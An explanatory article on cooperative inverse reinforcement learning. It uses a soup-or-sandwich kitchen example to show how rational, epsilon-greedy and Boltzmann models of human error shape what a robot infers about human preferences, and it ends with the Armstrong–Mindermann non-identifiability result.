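# Imperfectly rational and randomly exploring humans in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

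## The cooperative game and three ways a human can fall short of rationality

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person (the "human") and an AI system (the "robot") who share a task. Both earn the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot has to work this out from her behaviour while both of them are already acting. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model as a formal version of the value alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its user actually wants.

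What the robot can learn therefore depends on its model of how the human's wishes lead to actions. The first solutions of the game assumed a perfectly rational human, who always takes the best available action. Real people reach for the wrong jar by mistake, take less care when the options differ only slightly, and try things because they don't yet know what they like. Each of these behaviors needs its own model of the human, and the choice of model affects the reward the robot infers, the plan that serves the human best, and the algorithms that can find that plan.

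### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a tuple M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, with these parts:

- S is the set of world states, which both players can see.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, is the true one, and it stays the same throughout the game.
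- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, a single number that both players receive.
- P₀(s, θ) is the probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor: a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now.

First, a starting state and a θ are drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see each other's actions. The robot receives the reward but cannot use it to infer θ, because its policy (the rule that maps what it has seen to an action) may depend only on past states and actions. The human's policy may also depend on θ. An optimal solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Because the players share one reward, a human who gains from a better-informed robot already has a reason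 to inform it, so their objectives need no separate terms for teaching or learning.

### Soup or a sandwich

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a kitchen as their running example. The human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), but she cannot tell the robot which. Malik and colleagues include this restriction to reflect the trouble people have specifying what they want. On each turn, both players prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Each player receives a reward of 1 if they make the right dish and 0 otherwise. The reward parameter θ is the dish the human wants.

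The robot's belief is the probability it assigns to the human wanting each dish, which starts at one half for each. After every human action, the robot updates its belief using Bayes' rule, so the new probability of a dish is proportional to its old probability times the chance that a human who wants that dish would have taken that action.

The robot compares conditional plans, each of which specifies a robot action now and a further plan for each possible human response. Suppose that two turns remain, the counter is empty, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). One plan, close to an example of Malik and colleagues, is to make meat now and then match the human, adding bread if she made bread, tomatoes if she made tomatoes, and nothing otherwise. A rational human who knows this plan gets her dish either way. If she wants a sandwich, she makes bread and then stops. If she wants soup, she makes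 tomatoes, and then bread while the robot adds the second tomatoes. The plan is worth 1 for either dish, and the list of these values, (1, 1), is its α-vector at the empty counter. A fixed plan of meat now and tomatoes next has the α-vector (0, 1), because tomatoes ruin a sandwich. The value of a plan to an uncertain robot is the average of its α-vector, weighted by the robot's belief about the dish. At even odds, the matching plan is worth 1 and the fixed plan ½. The fixed plan is no better under any belief, so it is dominated and the robot can discard it.

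The human's Q-value for an action is the total reward she can expect if she takes it now and both players then act in a specified way. If the robot follows the matching plan, a human who wants soup has a Q-value of 1 for tomatoes and 0 for bread. The soup includes bread, but the robot would respond by adding a second portion, which is one too many. Her Q-values therefore depend on how the robot will respond and can't be worked out from the ingredients alone.

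Value iteration finds the best conditional plan by working backwards. It first values every one-turn plan in every state, then builds two-turn plans from a robot action and a one-turn plan for each human response, discards the dominated ones, and goes on in this way until it reaches the start of the game. Each step back is a Bellman update:

value of a plan in s = R(s) + γ × Σ P(aᴴ | s, plan) × T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) × (value in s′ of the further plan that aᴴ triggers)

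Here s includes the dish, and the sum runs over human actions and next states. The term P(aᴴ | s, plan) is the model of the human. It already appeared in Bayes' rule, so a change in the model alters both what the robot concludes from an action and what it expects from its own plans. (The number of plans grows fast enough to make the plain method impractical beyond very small kitchens, which is why Malik and colleagues set out to change the update.)

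### How the game differs from watching

CIRL takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older method that infers a reward function from a record of someone's behaviour. Malik and colleagues point out that IRL assumes the robot only watches and the human acts as an expert in isolation, with no regard for the robot's need to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of teaching a robot to make coffee. Making a cup as efficiently as possible while the robot silently watches is a poor way to teach it, and a sensible person would explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are. They also note that a robot should not adopt the reward it infers as its own, so a robot that learns its user wants coffee should not come to want coffee itself.

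If the human in the kitchen picks ingredients without considering the robot, she is part of the environment. The robot alone then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which it cannot see part of the state, in this case her dish. If she takes the robot into account, her actions depend on its belief and also change that belief. Such a pedagogic human may choose a slightly worse action because it makes her wishes clearer, whereas a literal human acts as if the robot were not learning from her. This distinction is separate from rationality, so either kind of human can be careful or careless.

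### Three models of human choice

Let the human have n actions, and let Q(a) be her Q-value for action a.

A rational human takes the action with the highest Q(a).

An ε-greedy human takes her best action with probability 1−ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random among all n actions. The random pick can also be the best action, so she takes that action with probability 1−ε+ε/n and each other action with probability ε/n. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) use the same mixture in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*.

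A Boltzmann-rational human takes action a with probability

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′)),

where the sum runs over all her actions a′ and β ≥ 0 measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows without limit she becomes rational. The ε-greedy model covers the same range, from ε = 1 to ε = 0, but it takes a different road between the ends.

A made-up example shows how much these departures from rationality differ. A human wants soup, the meat is already in the pot, and there are turns to spare. Adding tomatoes is her best move, with a Q-value of 1. Adding bread is nearly as good (0.9), wasting a turn is slightly worse (0.8), and adding a second portion of meat spoils the soup (0). The noise settings below come from a simulation by Malik and colleagues, but the Q-values are only for illustration.

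| Action | Q-value | Rational | ε-greedy, ε = 0.01 | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Boltzmann, β = 5 | Boltzmann, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 1.0 | 100% | 99.25% | 92.5% | 50.5% | 32.3% |
| Bread | 0.9 | 0% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 30.6% | 29.3% |
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 18.6% | 26.5% |
| Meat | 0.0 | 0% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 11.9% |

The Boltzmann human with β = 5 misses the best action about half the time, far more often than the ε-greedy human with ε = 0.1. Yet she ruins the soup only about once in 300 choices, compared with once in 40 for the ε-greedy human. Her expected loss is 0.07 per choice, almost all of it from bread and idle turns. The ε-greedy human's is about 0.03, roughly three quarters of it from ruining the soup. A robot designed to guard against human error would therefore have to address quite different mistakes in the two kitchens.

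This is because an ε-greedy human responds only to which action is best, while a Boltzmann human also responds to how much better it is. The ε-greedy human would still choose bread 2.5% of the time if its value fell from 0.9 to zero. For a Boltzmann human, the odds between two actions are exp(β × the difference between their Q-values), so a large difference makes an error very rare. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as doubling β, which means β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards. A human with β = 5 would make far fewer errors in a game where dinner is worth 100.

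### Where the noise models come from

The Boltzmann model began as a theory of choice among separate options. In the 1950s, R. Duncan Luce, working in mathematical psychology, started from an axiom which implies that a person picks option o with probability v(o) / Σ v(o′), where v measures how desirable an option is. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes how this led to the Boltzmann model. If desirability is the exponential of reward, the formula becomes the Luce–Shepard rule, and if the options are also courses of action, it becomes the Boltzmann model used in robotics. Economists call the same rule logit, and it underlies logit quantal response equilibrium, a solution concept in game theory. Neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists call it softmax, as *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes.

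In cognitive science, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) treated the way people read each other's actions as planning in reverse. An observer assumes that others tend to act rationally within their constraints, and infers which goal would best explain what they did. A CIRL robot makes the same inference, but it also has to act.

The exponential form has justifications besides its history. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it for a satisficing person, someone whose choices fall short of the best reward by a fixed amount on average. Of all the choice distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has maximum entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall gives a lower β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another justification, in which a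 person must spend energy to find out which option is best, but observes that other kinds of noise are just as plausible. Random-utility models, common in marketing research, add a random disturbance to each option's value and assume the person picks the highest total.

The best-known weakness of the Boltzmann rule is that it counts similar options separately. Bobu and colleagues gave online participants a choice between two equally short paths around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. Other participants chose between the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that only 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. This was one small task, with 37 people in the four-path condition, but the flaw is in the formula itself, so it will also affect a CIRL game in which a modeller lists two near-identical actions.

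The larger omission is bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper about training language models on human comparisons of their outputs, still calls Boltzmann rationality the standard model of human decisions. It adds that the usual practice of holding β fixed treats departures from the reward as uniform noise and leaves no place for systematic error. The ε-greedy model also leaves out systematic error. Neither model describes a person who always overrates bread, because that error is neither a random slip nor an occasional mistake that loses little reward.

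### Three things called exploration

The name "ε-greedy" comes from an exploration method in machine learning, and this origin creates an ambiguity that is important for CIRL.

In the multi-armed bandit, the simplest model of learning by trial, a player repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards. She must divide her choices between learning which arm is good and using what she has learned. An ε-greedy learner usually picks the arm with the best average so far, but occasionally picks one at random so that she doesn't settle on a poor arm without trying the others. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses "ε-greedy" only for this kind of learner, and "ε-optimal" for someone who knows the rewards and has a small probability of picking a worse arm. The ε-greedy human in the kitchen is ε-optimal in this sense, because she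 knows that she wants soup and her random actions are slips.

A slip carries no information about the reward, because it would have been equally likely if she had wanted the sandwich. It also does not affect her later behaviour, so she will be just as likely to reach for the tomatoes next time. The learning human, by contrast, tries an unfamiliar dish because she does not know its value, and what she tastes changes what she does afterwards. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who experiments with different arrangements of her desk while a robot watches. A robot that models her as a noisy expert will mistake the experiments for preferences. A better value of ε or β cannot fix this, because both models use Q-values computed from the true reward, and she does not know those Q-values.

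Exploration in yet another sense goes on inside the robot's planning software. For games too large for exact value iteration, Malik and colleagues adapt POMCP, a planner that estimates the values of actions from many simulated games. While it simulates, it picks the action with the highest score

estimated value + c × √(log N / N(a)),

where N is the number of visits to the situation so far, N(a) is the number of times it has tried action a there, and c sets how strongly it favours neglected actions. In the version of Malik and colleagues the simulated human's actions receive such a bonus as well. She may therefore do odd things in simulation that the real human would never do, simply because the planner has not yet counted their consequences. The bonus fades as visits accumulate, and in the limit of endless simulation the estimates approach the true Q-values. In a short run some of it remains,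 and the planner is then responding to a human slightly more erratic than the one in its model. None of this is a claim about how people behave.

### Why the first solutions assumed a rational human

The assumption that the human is rational comes partly from early IRL, which took observed behaviour to be optimal. Under this assumption, each choice adds the constraint that the reward of the chosen option is at least as high as that of every alternative. Jeon and colleagues show that the Boltzmann model gives the same constraints as β goes to infinity. These constraints are convenient to compute with, but a single human mistake can exclude the true reward.

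Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the optimal policy pair as a benchmark because it is the best that human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before she learned θ. A game between two players with different information is in general extremely hard to solve, but in CIRL the only private information is θ. They could therefore reduce the search for the best pair to a POMDP with a single decision-maker, and prove that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. The reduction assumes that someone can program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". The robot's policy from an optimal pair comes with no guarantee if the human does not follow hers, and Malik and colleagues reject as unrealistic the assumption that she always will.

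The 2016 paper did consider noise in one experiment. A simulated human demonstrated a navigation task to a robot, choosing her route to be instructive, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected her to be. The robot did worst at the extremes. When it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from her route, and when it expected perfection, it could not distinguish between the many rewards that would have led her to take the same route. It lost the least reward when it expected her to be somewhat noisy.

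## One observed choice: what an action reveals when the human may have slipped

The robot in the kitchen sees the human reach for the tomatoes. She may want soup, or she may want a sandwich and have reached for the wrong thing. How much the robot should change its belief about what she wants depends on how often she errs and which errors she makes. We assume for now that the robot knows both, because having to guess the error rate as well makes the problem harder.

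The inference can be worked out by hand in a simplified kitchen. The robot only watches as the human picks one of four ingredients: tomatoes, bread, meat or rice. Every time she picks, tomatoes are her best choice if she wants soup, and bread is her best choice if she wants a sandwich. The robot starts out treating soup and a sandwich as equally likely. The example is invented, and its numbers are calculated from the formulas rather than taken from an experiment.

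Bayes' rule is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds of soup after = odds of soup before × P(action | soup) / P(action | sandwich)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If her choices are independent once the dish is fixed, the robot multiplies by one such ratio for each choice it sees. The model of the human affects the result only through the probabilities in these ratios. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that Bayesian IRL in general can use any model of the expert, and that each model gives a different likelihood.

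### When errors are slips

A rational human who wants soup always picks tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich never does, so the robot can infer from a single tomato that she wants soup. But if she picks tomato, tomato, bread, the sequence has probability zero under both rewards, because the bread rules out soup and the tomatoes rule out a sandwich. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, and the robot's posterior belief is undefined.

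If she is now ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, she picks her best ingredient with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. A tomato multiplies the odds of soup by 0.925/0.025 = 37, which raises the robot's probability that she wants soup from 50% to 97.4%. Bread divides the odds by 37. The sequence tomato, tomato, bread therefore leaves odds of 37 to 1, the same as if she had picked one tomato and stopped. Meat has probability 0.025 whichever dish she wants, so it doesn't change the odds. With ε = 0.01, the factor is 0.9925/0.0025 = 397.

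For n ingredients, one of them best for each dish, the general rule is

odds after = odds before × (1 + n(1−ε)/ε)^(k−m),

where k counts her tomatoes and m her bread. The factor grows with n because a slip is less likely to land on any particular ingredient. With ten ingredients instead of four, a tomato from a human with ε = 0.1 is worth a factor of 91.

The robot can reach the same belief by first calculating the chance that she slipped. She slips and lands on tomatoes with probability 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025, and the overall chance of seeing tomatoes is 0.475, so the chance that the tomatoes were a slip is about 5.3%. If she slipped, the tomatoes carry no information and soup stays at 50%. If she didn't, she certainly wants soup. Weighting these two cases by their probabilities again gives 97.4%. The chance of a slip given tomatoes is lower than her overall slip rate of 10% because half of her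 slips land on meat or rice, where they are obvious.

Published likelihoods of this kind differ in small ways that change the numbers. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use an ε-greedy likelihood to judge whether a moving triangle in a grid world is pursuing one of four coloured targets or merely reacting to its surroundings. They spread the errors over the non-best actions only, so that ε is the probability of an actual mistake. At ε = 0.1 the best action then has probability 0.9, each of the other three 0.033, and the factor is 27 instead of 37. (Their human with ε = 0.075 is the same person as the usual one with ε = 0.1.)

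Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give every best action the same probability and every other action a lower one. Their learner chooses the situations in which it requests a demonstration, and they prove that under suitable conditions its chance of settling on the wrong reward shrinks exponentially with the number of requests.

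An action is weaker evidence when it ties with others for best. Suppose rice is as good a start to the soup as tomatoes. A soup-lover who breaks ties at random now picks each 47.5% of the time, so seeing the human pick a tomato raises the odds of soup by a factor of only 19. Melo and Lopes want to avoid treating rewards with many best actions differently from rewards with few. When ties can occur, they switch to a more cautious update, in which the robot only registers whether the action was among the best for a given reward. With this update, the robot rules out wrong rewards more slowly.

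### When errors depend on their cost

The Boltzmann likelihood in Bayesian IRL goes back to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write β as α, which stands for the observer's confidence that the expert chooses well. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, use the same form but mention that one could instead describe the expert by how far her policy falls short of the optimum. The Boltzmann form is still used, for example in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

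If the human has β = 2 and the right ingredient is worth 1 more to her than any other, picking a tomato multiplies the odds of soup by e² = 7.4. If the right ingredient is worth only 0.1 more, the factor drops to e^0.2 = 1.22. A single tomato from the ε-greedy human multiplies the odds by 37 in both cases, so when the difference is 0.1, the human with β = 2 would have to pick eighteen tomatoes in a row to shift the odds about as much.

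| Human | P(tomato), wants soup | P(tomato), wants a sandwich | Odds of soup after one tomato | Odds after tomato, tomato, bread | Expected information from one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 100% | 0% | certain | undefined | 1 bit |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.01 | 99.25% | 0.25% | 397 | 397 | 0.97 bits |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 92.5% | 2.5% | 37 | 37 | 0.78 bits |
| Boltzmann, β = 2, worth 1 more | 71.1% | 9.6% | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.38 bits |
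| Boltzmann, β = 2, worth 0.1 more | 28.9% | 23.7% | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.004 bits |

The last column gives the average drop in the entropy of the robot's belief, which starts at one bit. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same quantity to decide where a learner should ask for its next demonstration. Observing a choice that barely matters to a Boltzmann human reduces the entropy very little.

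For any pair of rewards θ₁ and θ₂, the Boltzmann likelihood ratio for an action a is

exp(β·[Q(a; θ₁) − Q(a; θ₂)]) × Z(θ₂)/Z(θ₁), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(β·Q(a′; θ)).

In the kitchen, Z is the same for both dishes, so it cancels and leaves simple factors. It doesn't cancel in general. Suppose the robot also considers that she might be easy to please and value every ingredient at 2, while a soup-lover values tomatoes at 1 and the rest at 0. She picks a tomato. An easy-to-please human does that 25% of the time and a soup-lover 71%, so the odds should move 2.8 to 1 towards soup. A robot that leaves out Z compares e⁴ with e² and moves the odds 7.4 to 1 towards easy-to-please, only because that reward has bigger numbers. Ramachandran and Amir fold Z into one constant when they write down the posterior, although it varies with the reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, whose own likelihood keeps Z, call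 the resulting definition ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach.

### Which ingredient, and by how much

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis describe the aim of preference elicitation as finding out whether someone prefers one thing to another and, if so, by how much. In this kitchen, an ε-greedy human's choices can reveal what she prefers but not by how much. Suppose the robot knows that she wants soup, but not whether the tomatoes are worth 1 more to her than the alternatives or 0.1 more. An ε-greedy human picks them 92.5% of the time either way. The likelihood ratio is 1 for every action she could take, so the robot can't tell the two values apart however many choices it observes.

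With a Boltzmann human the frequencies differ, 71.1% against 28.9%. Each tomato multiplies the odds of the large difference by 2.46, and each other ingredient multiplies them by 0.41. If she picks tomatoes in 14 of 20 choices, which is about what a human with the large difference would do, the odds in favour of that difference are roughly 1,300 to 1. Her mistakes supply the information here, since it is their number that shows how little or how much they cost her. With enough data the robot can even read off the size directly:

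Q(a) − Q(b) = (1/β) × ln(P(a)/P(b)).

This also ranks the ingredients she likes less, whereas the ε-greedy human picks all of those equally often. (Without β, the robot can recover only the product of β and the difference.)

The choice still doesn't reveal the absolute values the human places on the options. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) write the Boltzmann probability of a choice using only the differences in value between the chosen option and the others. A human who values tomatoes at 1 and everything else at 0 therefore behaves exactly like one who values tomatoes at 5 and everything else at 4.

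Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, developed a general way to describe what remains hidden: they group together all rewards that would lead to the same data, because even unlimited data cannot separate them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the common models of human behaviour. For a Boltzmann human, two changes to the reward leave her behaviour as it was:

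- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state (zero once the game has ended). It amounts to a bonus for entering a state that she has to pay back on leaving. All Q-values in a state shift by the same amount, so the differences between them survive.
- The second change shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

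Changing the rewards doesn't affect how a rational human chooses if the best actions stay the same, even if every reward becomes ten times larger. The same is true of an ε-greedy human. Melo and Lopes treat two rewards as redundant if they have the same best actions everywhere, dropping one and adding its probability to the other's.

Whether the loss matters depends on what the robot does next. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward leads to the same result, so a robot that only has to repeat her best action in the same kitchen doesn't need to know the sizes of the rewards. A robot that is still unsure which dish she wants does need them, because if there is a 60% chance that she wants soup but getting the sandwich when she wants it would please her three times as much, it should make the sandwich.

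An ε-greedy human can still reveal how much more she values one option than another if she faces different choices. Suppose the tomatoes are in a shop down the road, and fetching them reduces her reward by 0.5. If she goes, the odds that she values soup at least 0.5 more than the best alternative at home rise by a factor of 37, again assuming four options. Further trips with different reductions would narrow the value down. A Boltzmann human reveals this information even when the choices stay the same.

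### Several steps

In a game that lasts longer than one choice, the likelihood has to use Q-values rather than immediate rewards, because nothing in the kitchen earns a reward until the dish is finished. A robot that judged her first tomato by its immediate reward would value it at zero, like every other ingredient, and would learn nothing from her choice.

Suppose each dish needs two more portions of its own ingredient, finishing it is worth 1, γ = 0.9, and a wrong ingredient ruins the dish. For a Boltzmann human with β = 2, the choice of the last portion has a factor of e² = 7.4, as before. The choice before it has a Q-value of 0.9 and a factor of e^1.8 = 6.0. If a wrong ingredient only wastes a turn, the first choice has a Q-value of 0.9 for the right ingredient and 0.81 for a wrong one, so its factor falls to 1.2. The robot should therefore learn much less from a Boltzmann human's choices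 when she can repair her errors. For an ε-greedy human, the factor is 37 in all these cases.

These figures assume that she will make no mistakes after the current choice. Ramachandran and Amir use such optimal Q-values, although their expert can err at every step. If her Q-values account for her getting the last portion right only 71% of the time, the first tomato is worth 0.64 and its factor is 3.6. Skalse and colleagues also discuss a third version, the maximal causal entropy policy, which uses "soft" Q-values that add some value for varying her actions. Even a ruined dish then has some value as long as she has a choice left to make, and the factor falls to 2.4. Ghosal and colleagues use soft Q-values for demonstrations. The same β therefore describes a different human in each version.

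Multiplying the ratios over many steps also requires the human's policy to stay the same. Ramachandran and Amir assume this of their expert, and they expressly exclude one who explores with an ε-greedy policy. A human who slips at a constant rate satisfies the assumption, but one who is learning does not.

In the full game, her Q-values also depend on the robot's plan, so the same action can be evidence for different dishes. Kleine Büning and colleagues have the robot commit to a policy, then compute the human's Boltzmann probabilities from her Q-values under that policy. In the earlier example of the empty counter with two turns left, she can choose tomatoes, bread, meat or nothing. If she is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 and the robot follows the matching plan (meat now, then whatever she made), bread is her best move if she wants a sandwich and a mistake if she wants soup. Seeing her choose bread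 therefore multiplies the odds of sandwich over soup by 37.

If the robot has instead told her that it will make meat now and tomatoes next, soup still needs one portion of bread and one of tomatoes from her, in either order. A human who wants soup therefore picks each with probability 0.475. The sandwich can no longer be made, so a human who wants one has no best action and picks bread a quarter of the time. Choosing bread now shifts the odds 1.9 to 1 in favour of soup.

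## The unknown error rate: when the robot must guess how the human errs

In the last section, the robot knew how often the human errs and what kind of errors she makes. In a real kitchen it would know neither, so it has to assume an error rate, estimate one from her choices, or measure it beforehand on a task where it already knows what she wants.

### A wrong value for ε

Take the human who picks one of four ingredients, and let ε be her true error rate and ε̂ the rate the robot assumes. A tomato raises the robot's log-odds of soup by log[(1−ε̂+ε̂/4)/(ε̂/4)], bread lowers them by the same amount, and meat and rice leave them alone. If she wants soup, she picks tomatoes with probability 1−ε+ε/4 and bread with probability ε/4. The expected change in log-odds per choice is therefore

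(1−ε) · log[(1−ε̂+ε̂/4)/(ε̂/4)].

The first factor depends only on the human and the second only on the robot's assumption. The second is positive for any assumed rate ε̂ between 0 and 1, so the robot's belief moves towards soup on average as long as ε is below 1. If the robot starts at even odds, its best guess is always the dish whose ingredient she has picked more often.

The robot's confidence does depend on the error rate it assumes. If ε is 0.5 and the robot assumes 0.01, then after one tomato it puts the odds of soup at 397 to 1, when the correct odds are 5 to 1. It expects to be wrong in about one in 400 such cases but is wrong in one in six. If ruining dinner is much worse than taking another look, this robot will start cooking too early. If ε is 0.01 and the robot assumes 0.5, it wastes time instead, because it needs three tomatoes to become 99% sure when one would have been enough.

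The result depends on the dishes in this example being mirror images of each other. Suppose the robot also considers the possibility that she has no preference and picks all four ingredients equally often. She still wants soup, with ε = 0.5, and in eight choices she picks tomatoes five times and each of the other three ingredients once, exactly matching her long-run average.

| Assumed ε̂ | Soup against sandwich | Soup against no preference |
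|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 625 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 million to 1 | 1 to 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 25 billion to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |

With ε̂ = 0.01, the robot has nearly ruled out both the sandwich and the soup. A soup-lover who errs that rarely is so unlikely to pick three wrong ingredients in eight that indifference explains the choices better. More data makes this worse, since for this human any assumed rate below about 0.115 leads the robot to conclude "no preference" in the long run. A robot that has to guess the rate should guess high, which avoids this problem. If ε̂ is above ε, the human picks tomatoes even more often than the robot expects of a soup-lover, so the evidence keeps favouring soup.

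### A constant pull towards one ingredient

Errors that always go the same way are more dangerous. Suppose the bread stands next to the human's hand, and with probability q she takes it out of habit, whatever she wants. The rest of the time she is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1. The robot has the right ε but doesn't know about the habit. If she wants soup, the expected change in its log-odds of soup per choice is

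[(1−q)(1−ε) − q] · log 37,

which is negative once q exceeds about 0.47. At q = 0.6 she picks bread 61% of the time and tomatoes 37%. Twenty choices with twelve bread, seven tomatoes and one meat leave the robot at 37⁵, or 69 million to 1, in favour of a sandwich she doesn't want.

A robot that knew about the habit would treat bread as weak evidence, because she takes it 61% of the time if she wants soup and 97% if she wants a sandwich. The factor for tomatoes would stay at 37. From the same twenty choices, this robot would put the odds at 360 million to 1 in favour of soup.

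No value of ε̂ corrects the first robot's mistake, because the assumed rate changes only the size of each step. When the options differ little in value, a much weaker habit leads to the same mistake. For example, suppose a Boltzmann human with β = 2 values tomatoes 0.1 above everything else. If habit makes bread seem 0.2 better than it is, she picks bread 31.7% of the time and tomatoes 25.9%. A robot choosing between the two dishes will slowly settle on the sandwich.

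### Estimating the errors and the reward together

The robot could treat the error rate as one more unknown, give every combination of dish and error rate a probability, and update them all together. How well this works depends on the human model.

A robot can estimate an ε-greedy human's ε from the actions that are wrong whichever dish she wants. Meat and rice are wrong for both dishes, and she picks one or the other with total probability ε/2. If the robot sees 6 such picks in 120 choices, it can estimate ε at about 0.1 before it knows which dish she wants. It still learns nothing about how much the dish is worth to her.

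With a Boltzmann human, the robot can recover only the product of β and the reward. If her β is 0.2 and the robot assumes β̂ = 2, it will rank the ingredients correctly but conclude that dinner matters a tenth as much as it does. When it later has to weigh dinner against something whose value it knows, it will give up dinner too easily. The robot can avoid this only if something else fixes the scale, such as a task whose reward it already knows.

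Joint estimation doesn't correct for the bread habit either. A robot that fits ε to the twenty choices will infer that the human wants a sandwich and has an ε of about 0.53. The odds for the sandwich then fall from 69 million to 1 to about 1,800 to 1, but the robot is still wrong. It could at least notice the problem, because an ε-greedy human who wants a sandwich would pick tomatoes, meat and rice about equally often, and this one has picked them seven times, once and never. A Boltzmann model with a free value for each ingredient would fit the habit perfectly, ranking bread first and tomatoes second, and further observation would not reveal a misfit.

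### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a human as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. The robot must infer R from her policy π = p(R). For simplicity, the policy is deterministic and the robot already knows all of it, so watching her would teach it nothing more.

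They prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. The proof is a single step: choose the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Every reward function is then compatible with everything she does. They single out three pairs, none of which anyone would accept as a description of a person:

- The fully rational pair has a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each state and 0 for everything else, and a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account, the human with the bread habit wanted bread every time she took it.
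- The anti-rational pair reverses both signs. She hates everything she does, and her planner reliably picks the worst action.
- The indifferent pair has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that returns π regardless.

This ambiguity is more serious than the one about the size of rewards, because it leaves even the order of her preferences open. Rescaling a reward doesn't change that order. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from work on corrupted reward signals to show how much reward the robot could lose. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

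Armstrong and Mindermann find that giving simple explanations more weight than complicated ones doesn't help here, although it usually removes results of this type. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program that produces any compatible pair can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs above. Those three are therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The true pair and its negative differ by two minus signs, so favoring simplicity doesn't even distinguish what she wants from what she wants to avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count running time, and a rule that planner and reward must be about equally complex. That rule would exclude the three pairs, but one could easily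 build others that spread the complexity more evenly.

The claim that a preference for simplicity would actively favour the bad pairs is weaker than the rest of the argument. It requires the sensible pair to be clearly more complex than the bad ones. The theorem doesn't need this assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. Their evidence is that human biases take a lot of detail to describe (anchoring, for instance, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine) and that people disagree about what counts as rational.

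The models in the kitchen example avoid the theorem by allowing very few planners, using assumptions that don't come from the data. The Boltzmann model assumes that β can't be negative. A human with β = −2 and the signs of all her rewards reversed would choose exactly as one with β = 2 does, and only this assumption excludes her. The ε-greedy model assumes that the human's most frequent action is her best one.

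### Assumptions that could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are likely. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others are being irrational, and often reach the same judgements. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

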